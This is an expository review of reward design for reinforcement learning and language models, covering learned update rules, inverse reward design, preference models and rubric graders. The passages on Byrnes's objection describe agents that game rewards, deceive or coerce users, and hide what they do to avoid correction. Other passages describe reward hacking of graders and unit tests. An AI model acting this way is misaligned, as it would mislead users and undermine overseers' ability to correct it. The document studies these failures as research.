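| Game | Untrained rule | Rule from random games | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
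| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| Lunar Lander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Q*bert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Gaspard had only one discovery run and about 225 million agent steps, while Disco57 needed about 34 billion steps to reach its best rule. More training might close the gap with DQN, or the random games might lack something important, such as rewards that require long-term planning.

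Disco103 also trailed DQN on four of the six games. This is consistent with its Atari record, because Gaspard's agents were small networks that received the game's memory instead of images, and they trained for 4 million steps. So even a state-of-the-art rule can lose to a much older algorithm when the agent and the training budget change. Booth and colleagues found that how well a reward function works also depends on context.

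*Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) tests Disco103, a learning rule that keeps a memory of the agent's training so far. Luo multiplied all the rewards in Catch, a simple ball-catching game, by a constant, which doesn't change the best policy but can disrupt a learning rule. Disco103 trained good agents when rewards were anywhere from a thousandth to a thousand times their normal size. When Luo erased its memory after every update, it failed if rewards were smaller than normal.

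Memory from the wrong setting can be harmful. Luo gave new agents with tiny rewards a memory from agents whose rewards had been a million times larger. The new agents scored 0.53 out of about 1 if the memory could change, but only 0.02 if Luo kept restoring the original.

In another test, Luo reversed the controls partway through training. Disco103 led DQN by 0.52 on a measure of performance after the switch, but this lead came from a difference in replay buffer size, not from the learned rule. Buffer size affected how long each agent kept learning from outdated experience. DQN led by 0.09 when the buffers were the same size and by 0.32 when they were cleared at the switch.

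Disco103 was discovered with agents that trained alone. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) paired agents that used it with partners that were also learning. In a short navigation task, the team's score rose by 1.07. But when they put the trained agent with its partner's original, untrained policy, the pair scored 0.12 less than before any training, so the agent had become a slightly worse match for an untrained partner.

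In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen, agents trained with Disco103 did better with unfamiliar partners than agents trained with MAPPO, a standard algorithm for teams. With unfamiliar partners, Disco103's agents scored 10.0 and MAPPO's scored only 3.0, though MAPPO's scored 18.5 with their training partners. MAPPO's agents had learned habits that suited one partner, and they blocked or bumped into unfamiliar partners more than twice as often.

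### Rules written as code

A learned rule can also be a program. Language models can write and revise learning algorithms, much as Eureka revises rewards. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, compared this approach with several ways of training and simplifying neural rules. Language models found good algorithms after relatively few trials, provided they started from a good hand-written one. Language models typically need to test tens of candidates, whereas an earlier search that mutated programs at random tested 30,000 in a single run.

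When the update rule is a neural network, Goldie and colleagues recommend training a second network to copy it. This requires no additional experience in the environment, and the copy sometimes works better than the original. Translating a neural rule into a readable formula was less successful when the rule had a memory or many inputs.

In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) used a language model to revise five parts of existing algorithms, first one at a time and then together. Their program gave each candidate a short training run and reserved full training for five finalists. This reduced the computing time for a search from an estimated 1,330 GPU-hours to 87.

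The evolved programs beat their starting versions in all 26 combinations of task and algorithm. For SAC, an algorithm for continuous control, the median gain was 40% over the team's own implementation. When the search started from stronger open-source code on nine of the tasks, the median gain was 2.6%. Much of the 40% gain may therefore have come from fixing weaknesses in the team's implementation.

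The results are also noisy. The largest gain, a factor of 363, came on a task in which a robot arm pushes an object. The average return rose from 5 to 1,825, with a standard deviation of 1,875 over three runs. The program chose each winner using the same runs that produced its reported score, so the gains are probably somewhat too high.

Other searches give the language model more freedom. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026), the model writes whole update rules that need not use value estimates or any other familiar structure, and the resulting rules are competitive with standard algorithms. *DiscoGen* (2026) tested AI agents on a wide range of algorithm-design tasks and found that they succeeded less often when they had more parts to change. Many failures were simple syntax errors or code that worked only for data of the same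 size as the training data. The successful algorithms also did less well relative to the standard ones on new datasets.

### How far a learned rule can be inspected

Code has the advantage that people can read it, which can help them tell whether a small gain reflects a hard task or a poor search. The score alone doesn't show this. For a four-legged robot called Ant, RLDiscover's search improved the score by only 1.4%. Li and colleagues read the winning program and found that three of its parts hadn't changed. It also lacked a loss function that is less sensitive to extreme errors, an improvement that nearly all the other winners had. They concluded that the search had stalled and restarted it from better code, which led to a 27% gain.

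Reading a program doesn't show everything it will do, though. One evolved program for picking up and placing an object had returns of 2.9, 2,887 and 3.9 in three training runs that differed only in their random seeds.

Understanding a neural rule requires experiments. Researchers can check what its predictions correlate with. In DiscoRL, some predictions correlate with upcoming large rewards or with how random the agent's future choices will be. Researchers can also change one part of the rule and measure the effect, as Luo did with the memory. Behaviour alone doesn't reliably show how the rule works. Luo tried three ways of encoding Disco103's value estimates, and all three scored above 0.99 on Catch, although the network used the encodings differently. Converting a rule like Disco103 to a formula is unlikely to help much, because it has a memory and many inputs.

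### The reward stays the same

All these methods take the environment's reward as given. DiscoRL's meta-gradient favours rules that help agents earn more of it, and RLDiscover selects the programs with the highest return, so neither can detect a poorly chosen reward.

A better learning rule can then make the outcome worse. In the corridor with a bonus for every step forward, stepping back and forth forever earned more than reaching the goal. A stronger learner would be more likely to discover this loop than a weak one, which might settle for reaching the goal. Measured by the environment's reward, the stronger learner would be an improvement.

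The designer could give the outer loop a separate task measure, as Singh and colleagues did when they searched for rewards. Even then, a learned rule might optimize for something else. People also still have to supply the task measure, and they often find it easier to show what they want, or to choose between examples, than to write it down.

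## Inferring the reward from people

A designer who can't write a good reward can still supply evidence about it. People can demonstrate a task, choose between two examples of behaviour, or write a rough reward for a program to interpret. The program then infers the reward that best explains what they did. This requires a model of how people's behaviour depends on what they want, and any mistakes in that model carry over to the inferred reward.

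### Learning from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that explains it. Ng and Russell introduced the problem formally in 2000, and researchers have since used it to study animals and to train machines on tasks whose rewards are hard to write. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses its two main difficulties, which are that many rewards fit the same behaviour and that every model of human behaviour is partly wrong.

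The first difficulty is that many rewards can explain the same behavior. Suppose a person in the corridor with a goal three steps away walks straight to the goal, which ends the run. A reward of 2 at the goal explains this, but so does a reward of 200, or a penalty of 1 for every step. Even a reward of 0 everywhere fits, because all policies are then equally good. Each of these rewards still fits if a potential-based hint is added to it.

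This ambiguity does little harm when an agent only copies the person in the same corridor, but it can change what the agent does elsewhere. Suppose a new corridor has a side door one step away that also ends the run. With a reward of 2 at the goal and γ = 0.9, going to the goal is worth 1.62 and leaving by the door is worth 0, so the agent goes to the goal. With a penalty of 1 per step, going to the goal is worth −2.71 and leaving by the door is worth −1, so the agent leaves by the door. Watching the person in both corridors would rule out one of these rewards. As Skalse and Abate note, Cao and colleagues showed in 2021 that combining several environments can reduce the ambiguity.

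A program can also learn from people's mistakes. Many algorithms assume that people are Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose better actions more often but sometimes choose worse ones. How often a person picks the second-best action then indicates how close it is to the best. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning a task. If the program assumes only that their average shortfall from the best policy eventually disappears, it can in general infer only the preferred action in each situation. If it assumes Boltzmann rationality, it can infer the whole reward, with an error bound that depends on how often the learner visits each situation.

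Real people differ systematically from these models. For example, someone might prefer $10 today to $11 tomorrow, but $11 in 31 days to $10 in 30 days. No constant discount factor fits both choices, because the first requires a daily γ below 10/11 and the second a γ above it. People also tend to be sensitive to risk, while most algorithms assume they care only about average reward. In 2021, Chan and colleagues found that a wrong behavioural model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that a more accurate model reduces them.

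A program could try to learn the behavioural model and the reward together, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour alone can't determine both. For example, a person who pursues a reward perfectly behaves exactly like a person who has the opposite reward and always chooses the worst action for it. Armstrong and Mindermann also showed that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out such degenerate solutions, so the designer has to assume something about people that the data can't confirm.

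### Learning from comparisons

Some tasks are hard to demonstrate but easy to judge. Few people can make a simulated robot do a backflip, for instance, but most can pick the better of two attempts. Muslimani and colleagues used such judgements to check an existing reward, but a program can also use them to build a new one.

The standard model of these choices comes from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes it as the most common way to model human feedback in reward learning. The probability that a person prefers A to B is

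P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(R(A) − R(B)))),

where R is the total reward of each option and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. Suppose a smooth taxi ride is worth 8, a fast but jerky one is worth 5, and β is 0.5. The probability that a passenger chooses the smooth ride is 1/(1 + e^(−1.5)) ≈ 0.82. With β = 0 the choice would be a coin toss, and with β = 2 the passenger would choose the smooth ride 99.8% of the time.

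To learn a reward, the program reverses this calculation, adjusting the reward until people's answers are as probable as possible. If 82 of 100 passengers chose the smooth ride and β is 0.5, a reward gap of about 3 fits best. A smaller gap makes the 82 answers less likely, and a larger one makes the other 18 less likely. The answers don't completely determine the reward, because the probabilities stay the same if we add 10 to the rewards of both rides, or double all rewards while halving β.

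People usually compare short clips of behaviour, and a neural network called a reward model learns to predict their choices by giving each step a reward. The agent then trains on the network's output. Companies train language models with reward models of this kind. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that most systems treat this output as correct once the agent starts training, however uncertain the network was.

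Comparisons take up people's time, so some methods choose the most informative pairs to ask about. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested one such method on 12 simulated control tasks. It learned at least as well as the alternatives on most tasks but did much worse on two. In the main experiments, a program answered the questions and always chose the run with the higher reward, so these results don't show how well the method works when people make mistakes.

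### When people err or disagree

The Bradley–Terry formula allows for random mistakes, but it assumes that everyone judges by the same reward. Suppose half the passengers strongly prefer smooth rides and half strongly prefer fast ones. The answers split evenly, so the program assigns both rides the same reward, even though every passenger strongly prefers one of them. It would do the same if the passengers had no preference and answered at random.

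*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research to argue that many answers don't express a stable preference. In the 1960s, Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Other people form a view on the spot, so it depends on the wording or order of the options.

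Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this kind of inconsistency in two sets of human ratings for AI systems. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority judgement about harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale, so the result depends heavily on which raters are included. The remaining raters weren't necessarily right, and some of those removed may have had real but context-dependent views. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one option is clearly better.

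Consistency checks also miss raters who understand the question differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and both can be consistent. The remedy is to rewrite the question. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists further sources of error, including raters who favour long or confident answers and raters whose standards drift over time. Collecting more answers of the same kind would not remove a bias that raters share, because the program would only learn it more precisely.

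If the disagreement reflects different values, the program can learn more than one reward. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* uses a method that learns a small set of basic rewards from many people, then describes each new person as a mixture of them, which requires relatively few answers from that person. Someone still has to decide how to combine people's rewards when the agent can take only one action. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting* instead lowers the reward wherever raters' scores vary widely. This discourages the agent from exploiting doubtful ratings, but it could also steer the agent away from anything controversial, including options that some people value highly.

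### Treating a written reward as evidence

Even a reward that someone has written down can be treated as evidence of what they want instead of as an instruction. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer who builds a robot to reach a target. She expects it to meet grass and dirt, so she writes a reward that favours dirt paths, without considering lava. A robot that follows her reward literally may drive into lava because the reward doesn't penalise it.

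Singh and colleagues' optimal reward makes up for an agent's limits, while Hadfield-Menell and colleagues address the designer's limits. They assume that a designer is likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour that serves the designer's true goal in the environment the designer had in mind.

To express this as a formula, they describe a run by its features, such as the number of steps on grass and on dirt. Let w be the true weight of each feature and w̃ the weights Alice wrote. Let φ̃ be the average features of the runs that result from w̃ in the training environment. The true value of those runs is w · φ̃, which means multiplying each feature by its true weight and adding up the results. The likelihood of the written reward is

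P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w · φ̃),

where β measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible true reward:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · φ̃)/Z(w).

P(w) is the probability before seeing Alice's reward. Z(w) adds up exp(β w · φ̃) for every reward she could have written.

Suppose the training map has two routes to the target, one with four grass steps and one with six dirt steps. The true reward for a dirt step is −1, and the robot considers it equally likely that the true reward for a grass step is −1 or −2. The reward Alice wrote leads the robot along the dirt route. For simplicity, assume that her only alternative was a reward that leads it across the grass, and that β = 1. If a grass step is −2, the dirt route totals −6 and the grass route −8, so the chance that she would write her reward is 1/(1 + e^(−2)) ≈ 0.88. If a grass step is −1, the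 totals are −6 and −4, and the chance is 0.12. After seeing her choice, the robot therefore raises its probability that a grass step is −2 from 50% to 88%.

Lava is different because neither route contains any. Its weight is multiplied by 0 in every term, including those in Z(w), so the likelihood doesn't depend on lava's true weight. Alice's reward gives lava a weight of 0, but this doesn't change the robot's beliefs about lava.

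Suppose the robot reaches a new map where a shortcut takes four dirt steps and one lava step, and a detour takes eight dirt steps. The robot considers three values for lava equally likely.

| True value of a lava step | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14 | −8 |
| 0, as Alice wrote | −4 | −8 |
| +10 | 6 | −8 |
| Average | −4 | −8 |
| Worst case | −14 | −8 |

A robot that maximises average reward still takes the shortcut through the lava, even when it is uncertain about the reward. A cautious robot compares the worst cases and takes the detour. The same caution would make it avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that the robot could ask the designer instead.

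Worst-case planning also depends on the baseline the robot uses to score routes. If it scores both routes relative to the shortcut, the shortcut is always worth 0, while the detour is worth 6, −4 or −14. The detour now has the worse worst case, so the robot takes the shortcut through the lava. In a preliminary test, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by using the average features of the training runs as the baseline.

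They tested the method on grids where lava appeared only after training. Robots that used the method entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. The method also helped when a shortcut in the reward stopped working. Two sensors agreed about the terrain during training, but later one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The cautious robot went to the target on which both sensors agreed.

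In a harder test, the robot had no lava detector and received 50 numbers describing each square. The method still kept the robot away from lava when the designer's reward was a weighted sum of those numbers. The method did worse when the designer's reward instead used a classifier's labels of each square as dirt, grass or target. The labels aren't a weighted sum of the 50 numbers, so it was harder to find a weighted sum that matched the designer's intended behaviour and to estimate the uncertainty about it.

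These results depend on strong assumptions. The robot must have correct information about which environment the designer had in mind, which rewards the designer could have written, and how an agent would behave under each. The true reward must also be a weighted sum of features the robot can measure. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) relaxes this last requirement by allowing any set of rewards for which the program can approximate the probabilities.

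The assumption about designers is also questionable. No people wrote rewards in the 2017 experiments, and the model treats designers' mistakes as random. But most participants in Booth and colleagues' study made the same mistake, judging each step by itself. A robot that relied too heavily on those designers' rewards would draw confident but wrong conclusions.

Finding Z(w) also requires a lot of computation, because the program has to work out how an agent would behave under every reward the designer could have written. Ten weights with ten possible values each would require solving ten billion planning problems. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead use a sample of rewards, or treat the behaviour that the written reward produces as a set of demonstrations and apply inverse reinforcement learning. Both shortcuts still involve repeated planning, which limits the method to small environments.

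Designers can make the inference easier by writing several simple rewards. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each training environment, and the program looks for a true reward that explains all of them. The designer doesn't have to find one reward that works in every environment.

### Rewards that adapt in use

All these methods can collect evidence before the agent starts work. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose continuing to adjust the reward while people use the agent.

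Silver and Sutton object to rewards based on what experts think of an action before seeing its results. An agent trained this way can't discover a strategy that the experts underrate. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure an action's consequences. A cooking assistant, for example, would learn from whether people enjoyed the cake, not from an expert's opinion of the recipe.

A single measured signal rarely matches what a user wants, so a neural network would choose and combine signals to suit the request. For "improve my fitness", the reward might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. For "help me learn Spanish", it might depend on exam results. The user would also report how satisfied they are. An inner loop would train the agent on the measured signals, and an outer loop would adjust how the network combines them to increase the user's satisfaction. Silver and Sutton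 expect that a small amount of human feedback could direct a large amount of learning.

They argue that this could make agents safer, because an agent could notice that it was causing distress and its reward could change before it did serious harm. They also say that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods, and that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". The proposal is a sketch without experiments. In IBM's *Pioneering reinforcement learning researcher contemplates AI's future*, Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard reinforcement learning textbook with Sutton, hopes that such systems can take in their users' values but says he has no prescription for it.

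### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who researches how to control the goals of reinforcement learning agents, responded in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that powerful future agents will probably learn mainly from experience, but argues that this plan for their rewards would fail. His argument has five main premises:

1. These agents would get their motivation almost entirely from reward. Most people have innate social drives, and language models pick up human habits from human text, but neither would make such an agent care about its user.
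2. A program has to calculate the reward from measurements, and an agent can improve a measurement without giving the user what they want. It could attach a step counter to a paint shaker, or bribe whoever marks the Spanish exam.
3. The user's feedback is also a measurement. An agent could improve it by deceiving, pressuring or forcing the user.
4. Changing the mixture of signals doesn't help if every mixture rewards dangerous behaviour.
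5. Designers currently correct bad rewards by watching the agent, switching it off and changing something. An agent that plans well enough would anticipate this and work around it, for example by hiding what it was doing.

Byrnes concludes that the agent would cooperate only while cooperating served its own ends. He thinks a safe reward probably exists but that nobody yet knows what it is, and he has since called for a research field devoted to finding one.

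The third premise doesn't require a superhuman agent. Suppose users rate their satisfaction at 7 out of 10 after honest coaching and 9 after exaggerated progress reports. An outer loop that maximises these ratings will favour whichever reward produces the exaggerated reports. The fourth premise is harder to establish. Byrnes supports it with examples of signals that an agent could exploit, but these don't prove that every possible combination is dangerous. The fifth depends on how capable the agent becomes, so success with today's agents neither confirms nor refutes it.

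### Replies to Byrnes

Silver and Sutton's paper already contains a partial reply. People set goals for each other and revise them when someone games the system, and an agent's reward could be revised in the same way. One commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that a defender of Silver could go further and treat alignment as a normal engineering problem, which researchers can work through before agents become capable of catastrophic harm. Byrnes replied that nobody knows the problem is solvable until someone solves it. The fifth premise is the main point of disagreement, because repeated correction works only while the agent can't prevent it.

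Another commenter challenged the examples of forced feedback. Early in training, an agent is too weak to coerce anyone and would get negative feedback for trying, so it might learn not to try. The commenter thought the agent was more likely to learn a complicated stand-in for reward, which would make it fail badly in unfamiliar situations. The commenter's preferred example of a gamed reward was an agent that produces what people believe is good instead of what is good. Byrnes answered that a capable learner keeps learning beyond its first lessons. A chess program learns early that losing its queen is bad, but it can still discover a winning queen sacrifice later.

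A third reply was that reward hacking would make the agents less capable as well as less safe. If agents learn to write research papers that look convincing but are wrong, companies will have to solve the problem before they can build anything more powerful. Byrnes thinks companies could avoid this by rewarding only results they have checked. A person could tell an agent to earn $1 billion, wait until the money was in the bank, and then press a reward button. This would produce a useful agent without making it care about anyone, and the method would fail once the agent could seize the button.

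The commenter then argued that people could safely use restricted AI systems to do alignment research, because checking a solution is usually much easier than finding one. Byrnes doubted this, because alignment experts have disagreed for years about which arguments are correct, and an agent rewarded for convincing them might learn only to be convincing.

Inverse reward design suggests another response to the third premise, which is to treat satisfaction as evidence about what the user wants instead of maximising it. Suppose 90% of satisfied users report satisfaction, and so do 20% of dissatisfied users. Starting from even odds, a report of satisfaction raises the probability that the user is really satisfied to 82%. If the agent forces everyone to report satisfaction, the report is equally likely whether or not the user is satisfied, so the probability stays at 50% and the agent gains nothing.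 But this works only if the agent's model of people accounts for the pressure it puts on them. If the model assumes that all reports are honest, the agent still gains by forcing them. Byrnes expects similar difficulties with any learning system placed inside the reward, since it may change how an agent games the reward without stopping it.

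## Building rewards for language models

Language models are the most widely used agents that learn from inferred rewards. Each word or piece of a word the model writes is an action, and the reward usually arrives once, for the finished answer. In GRPO, a common training algorithm, the model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

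Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The reward can come from a model of human preferences, an automatic check or a written rubric, and designers often combine them.

### Preference models

A preference model is a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula. Its score predicts what the raters would prefer, so the model works even for requests with no single right answer, such as a request to write a poem.

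Collecting preference comparisons is expensive. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) cites more than 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2-Chat, a chatbot from Meta, and roughly 300,000 preference pairs for Tülu 3, a later open model.

Preference models also tend to learn superficial features such as length, formatting and raters' biases, as Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Rubrics as Rewards*. A language model can then raise its reward just by writing more. Accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons also doesn't show how well a reward will work in training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of grading errors, describes a checklist grader that was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard test but produced better language models when used in training.

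### Automatic checks

For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer by comparing the final number with the known solution or by running unit tests, which feed the code known inputs and check the outputs. Each check takes little compute, but someone has to supply the solution or write the tests. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out that the approach depends on having a verifiable answer.

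A reward based on an automatic check misses any fault the check doesn't test for. If three tests cover a sorting function, code that recognises those three lists and returns stored answers gets full marks. In mathematics, a model can reach the right number through faulty steps, and a reward based only on the final answer would accept them. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise such steps. It also reports that using automatic checks for closed questions and rubrics for open-ended ones worked better than using either alone.

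### Rubrics scored by another model

A rubric is a list of criteria that a second language model, the grader, applies to each answer. Gunjal and colleagues write the reward as

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k),

where each c is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is a weight. An exact-match check is the special case with one criterion. They set the weights by hand, at 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

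Suppose a rubric has one criterion of each kind. An answer that only meets the essential criterion and avoids the pitfall scores 1.9/2.9 ≈ 0.66. An answer that misses the essential point but meets the other three criteria gets the same score, so the weights don't make the essential criterion a requirement. Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weights could be brittle. They got better results by showing the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single overall score.

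In one experiment, researchers trained a model on 3,500 medical questions and tested it on 1,000 others from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by doctors.

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Overall score, with a reference answer for comparison | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a language model | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a language model that saw a reference answer | 35.9% |
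| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A language model could therefore write rubrics about as useful as human ones if it had a good answer to work from. In the main experiments, the same inexpensive model, GPT-4o-mini, graded answers in training and in the final HealthBench test, so part of the improvement on HealthBench may have come from learning to write answers that this grader scores highly. Training with rubrics also raised accuracy on a multiple-choice science test by up to 7% in relative terms, compared with training without a rubric.

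Writing rubrics by hand takes a lot of work. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025), people wrote about 10 criteria for each everyday question and 18 for each expert one, for a total of 33,554 criteria across the 1,864 expert training problems. The grader also has to read every answer the model writes during training, which pushes researchers towards graders that need little compute.

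In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same model once with a cheap grader and once with a more expensive one, then compared both graders' decisions with those of a panel of three stronger models. On medical answers, the cheap grader, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly credited 10.3% of criteria, while the more expensive GPT-OSS-120B wrongly credited 4.8%.

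The weaker grader's errors mattered more as the model learned to exploit them. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the grader had newly begun to credit. The share that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger grader. Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes. They gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion, assumed that an answer implied something it never stated, or accepted a related point in place of the required one.

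A better grader doesn't make up for an incomplete rubric. After medical training with the stronger grader, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 2.91 lower for conciseness and 0.85 lower for factual correctness.

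The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was for things an answer should contain, and only 8.6% was for avoiding errors and other faults. Adding material was therefore the easiest way to earn reward. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether a different balance would solve the problem. All their judges were also language models, which may overlook some of the same problems.

### Combining several rewards

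Suppose a coding agent's reward is

R = share of tests passed + a × rubric score − b × (lines of code / 100),

where the rubric score runs from 0 to 1 and covers how clear and maintainable the code is. Answer A passes all ten tests, has 300 lines and gets a rubric score of 0.5. Answer B passes nine tests, has 100 lines and gets 0.9. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.01, A earns 1 + 0.05 − 0.03 = 1.02 and B earns 0.9 + 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.98.

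| Rubric weight a | Length penalty b | Answer A | Answer B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.02 | 0.98 | A |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 1.12 | 1.16 | B |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.94 | B |

Raising either weight reverses the preference. Whether B should win depends on which test it failed. If that test covers a rare date format, a reviewer might reasonably prefer B's short, clear code. If it checks that the program never deletes a user's files, B is unacceptable at any weight. The designer can enforce this with a gate, which sets the reward to zero unless the essential tests pass. But a model that never passes those tests gets zero every time and has nothing to learn from.

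GRPO can also give a small difference in reward a large effect on training. In a group of two answers, each reward differs from the average by half the gap between the two rewards, and the standard deviation is also half the gap, so the advantages are 1 and −1 whether the gap is 0.04 or 0.4. In a larger group, if every answer passes all the tests and gets the same rubric score, only the length penalty determines which answers are reinforced, however small b is.

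### Rubrics that change during training

A fixed rubric becomes less useful as the model improves. Once every answer in a group meets a criterion, that criterion adds the same amount to each reward, and subtracting the group's average reward cancels it. The model may also develop faults that the rubric doesn't cover. Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a model praising its own answer as the most relevant advice, which often fools the grader.

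Their method, OnlineRubrics, adds criteria during training. At each step, a language model compares eight pairs of answers to a question, each with one answer from the current model and one from an earlier version. It looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into about eight new criteria. The table shows results on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares the trained model's answers with those of another language model. The last column corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

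| Training reward | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Overall score, no rubric | 42.2% | 26.9% |
| Fixed human rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| Growing rubrics, compared with the previous version | 55.0% | 30.4% |
| Growing rubrics, compared with the starting model | 54.0% | 31.5% |

Fixed rubrics raised the win rate by 16.4 points, but this gain disappeared after correction for length. Growing rubrics still raised the win rate by 2 to 3 points after the correction.

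*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces a rubric criterion only when every current answer gets full marks on it, which keeps the criteria that still separate good answers from bad ones. The researchers trained a small model to write video scripts and averaged its scores over four runs. With fixed rubrics, the model scored 72.0 out of 100. Replacing used-up criteria with penalties for flaws in the current scripts raised the score to 75.8, and replacing them with rewards for desirable qualities raised it to 74.0. The larger gain from penalties fits Mahmoud and colleagues' finding that rubrics underemphasize faults. GPT-5.4 wrote the new criteria and scored the final scripts, but people who compared scripts without knowing their source also favoured the method.

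Changing a rubric doesn't always help. Two earlier methods, which Tian and colleagues adapted to the same task, scored 71.6 and 70.4, slightly below fixed rubrics.

Other parts of the reward may need to change along with the criteria. In *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent can revise the criteria, how the grader scores them and the rule for combining the scores. For example, it might replace a sliding score for accuracy with a fixed penalty for invented statistics. Every five training steps, the program compares the current reward with several alternatives on the same recent answers, and keeps the current one unless an alternative is better.

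On a role-play test, training with EvoRS raised the model's score from 60.9 to 65.7, while training with four other rubric methods lowered it to between 58.6 and 60.0. EvoRS had a much smaller advantage in writing, where it scored 57.0 and the next best method scored 56.5.

Li and colleagues also started a new training run with the final reward system from EvoRS and kept it fixed throughout. The model scored 60.6 on role-play, slightly below its score before training. One explanation is that the best reward depends on what the model can already do, much as the best reward for Sorg's fishing agents depended on how long they had to learn. Another is that a model has more time to find weaknesses in a reward that never changes.

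*EvoRubrics* (2026) and *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) also train the model that writes the rubrics, alongside the one that answers the questions. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) improves the rubric for each question separately. Each round of revision adds computation, and the model that compares answers may misjudge complex code. Researchers generally test these methods against their own versions of earlier ones, so a neutral comparison like the one BIRD provided for robot rewards would make the rankings more convincing.

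### Searching for the training objective

Designers can skip the preference model and train a language model directly on pairs of answers. The objective then depends on a margin m, which measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. DPO, the best-known method of this kind, minimises the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)). An alternative is the exponential loss, e^(−m), which penalises a shift towards the rejected answer much more heavily. At a margin of −2, the exponential loss is 7.4 and the logistic loss is 2.1, while at a margin of 2 they are almost equal, at 0.14 and 0.13.

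*Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (Lu, Chan and Holt, 2024) used a language model to search for better losses. The model wrote each candidate loss as code, received the results of training with that loss, and proposed another. The best candidate, DiscoPOP, blends the logistic and exponential losses in proportions that adapt during training. It reached state-of-the-art results at the time and worked on tasks that weren't part of the search.

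DiscoPOP's search tested each loss directly on language models. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) instead searched for a loss using simulations of moving bodies, then transferred it to language models. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) extended the search to other parts of the reinforcement learning algorithm, such as how it calculates advantages.

### Automated alignment researchers

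Chen and colleagues let AI agents redesign almost the whole training method. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten faults in small open models, one fault at a time:

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in a document or tool output |
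| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
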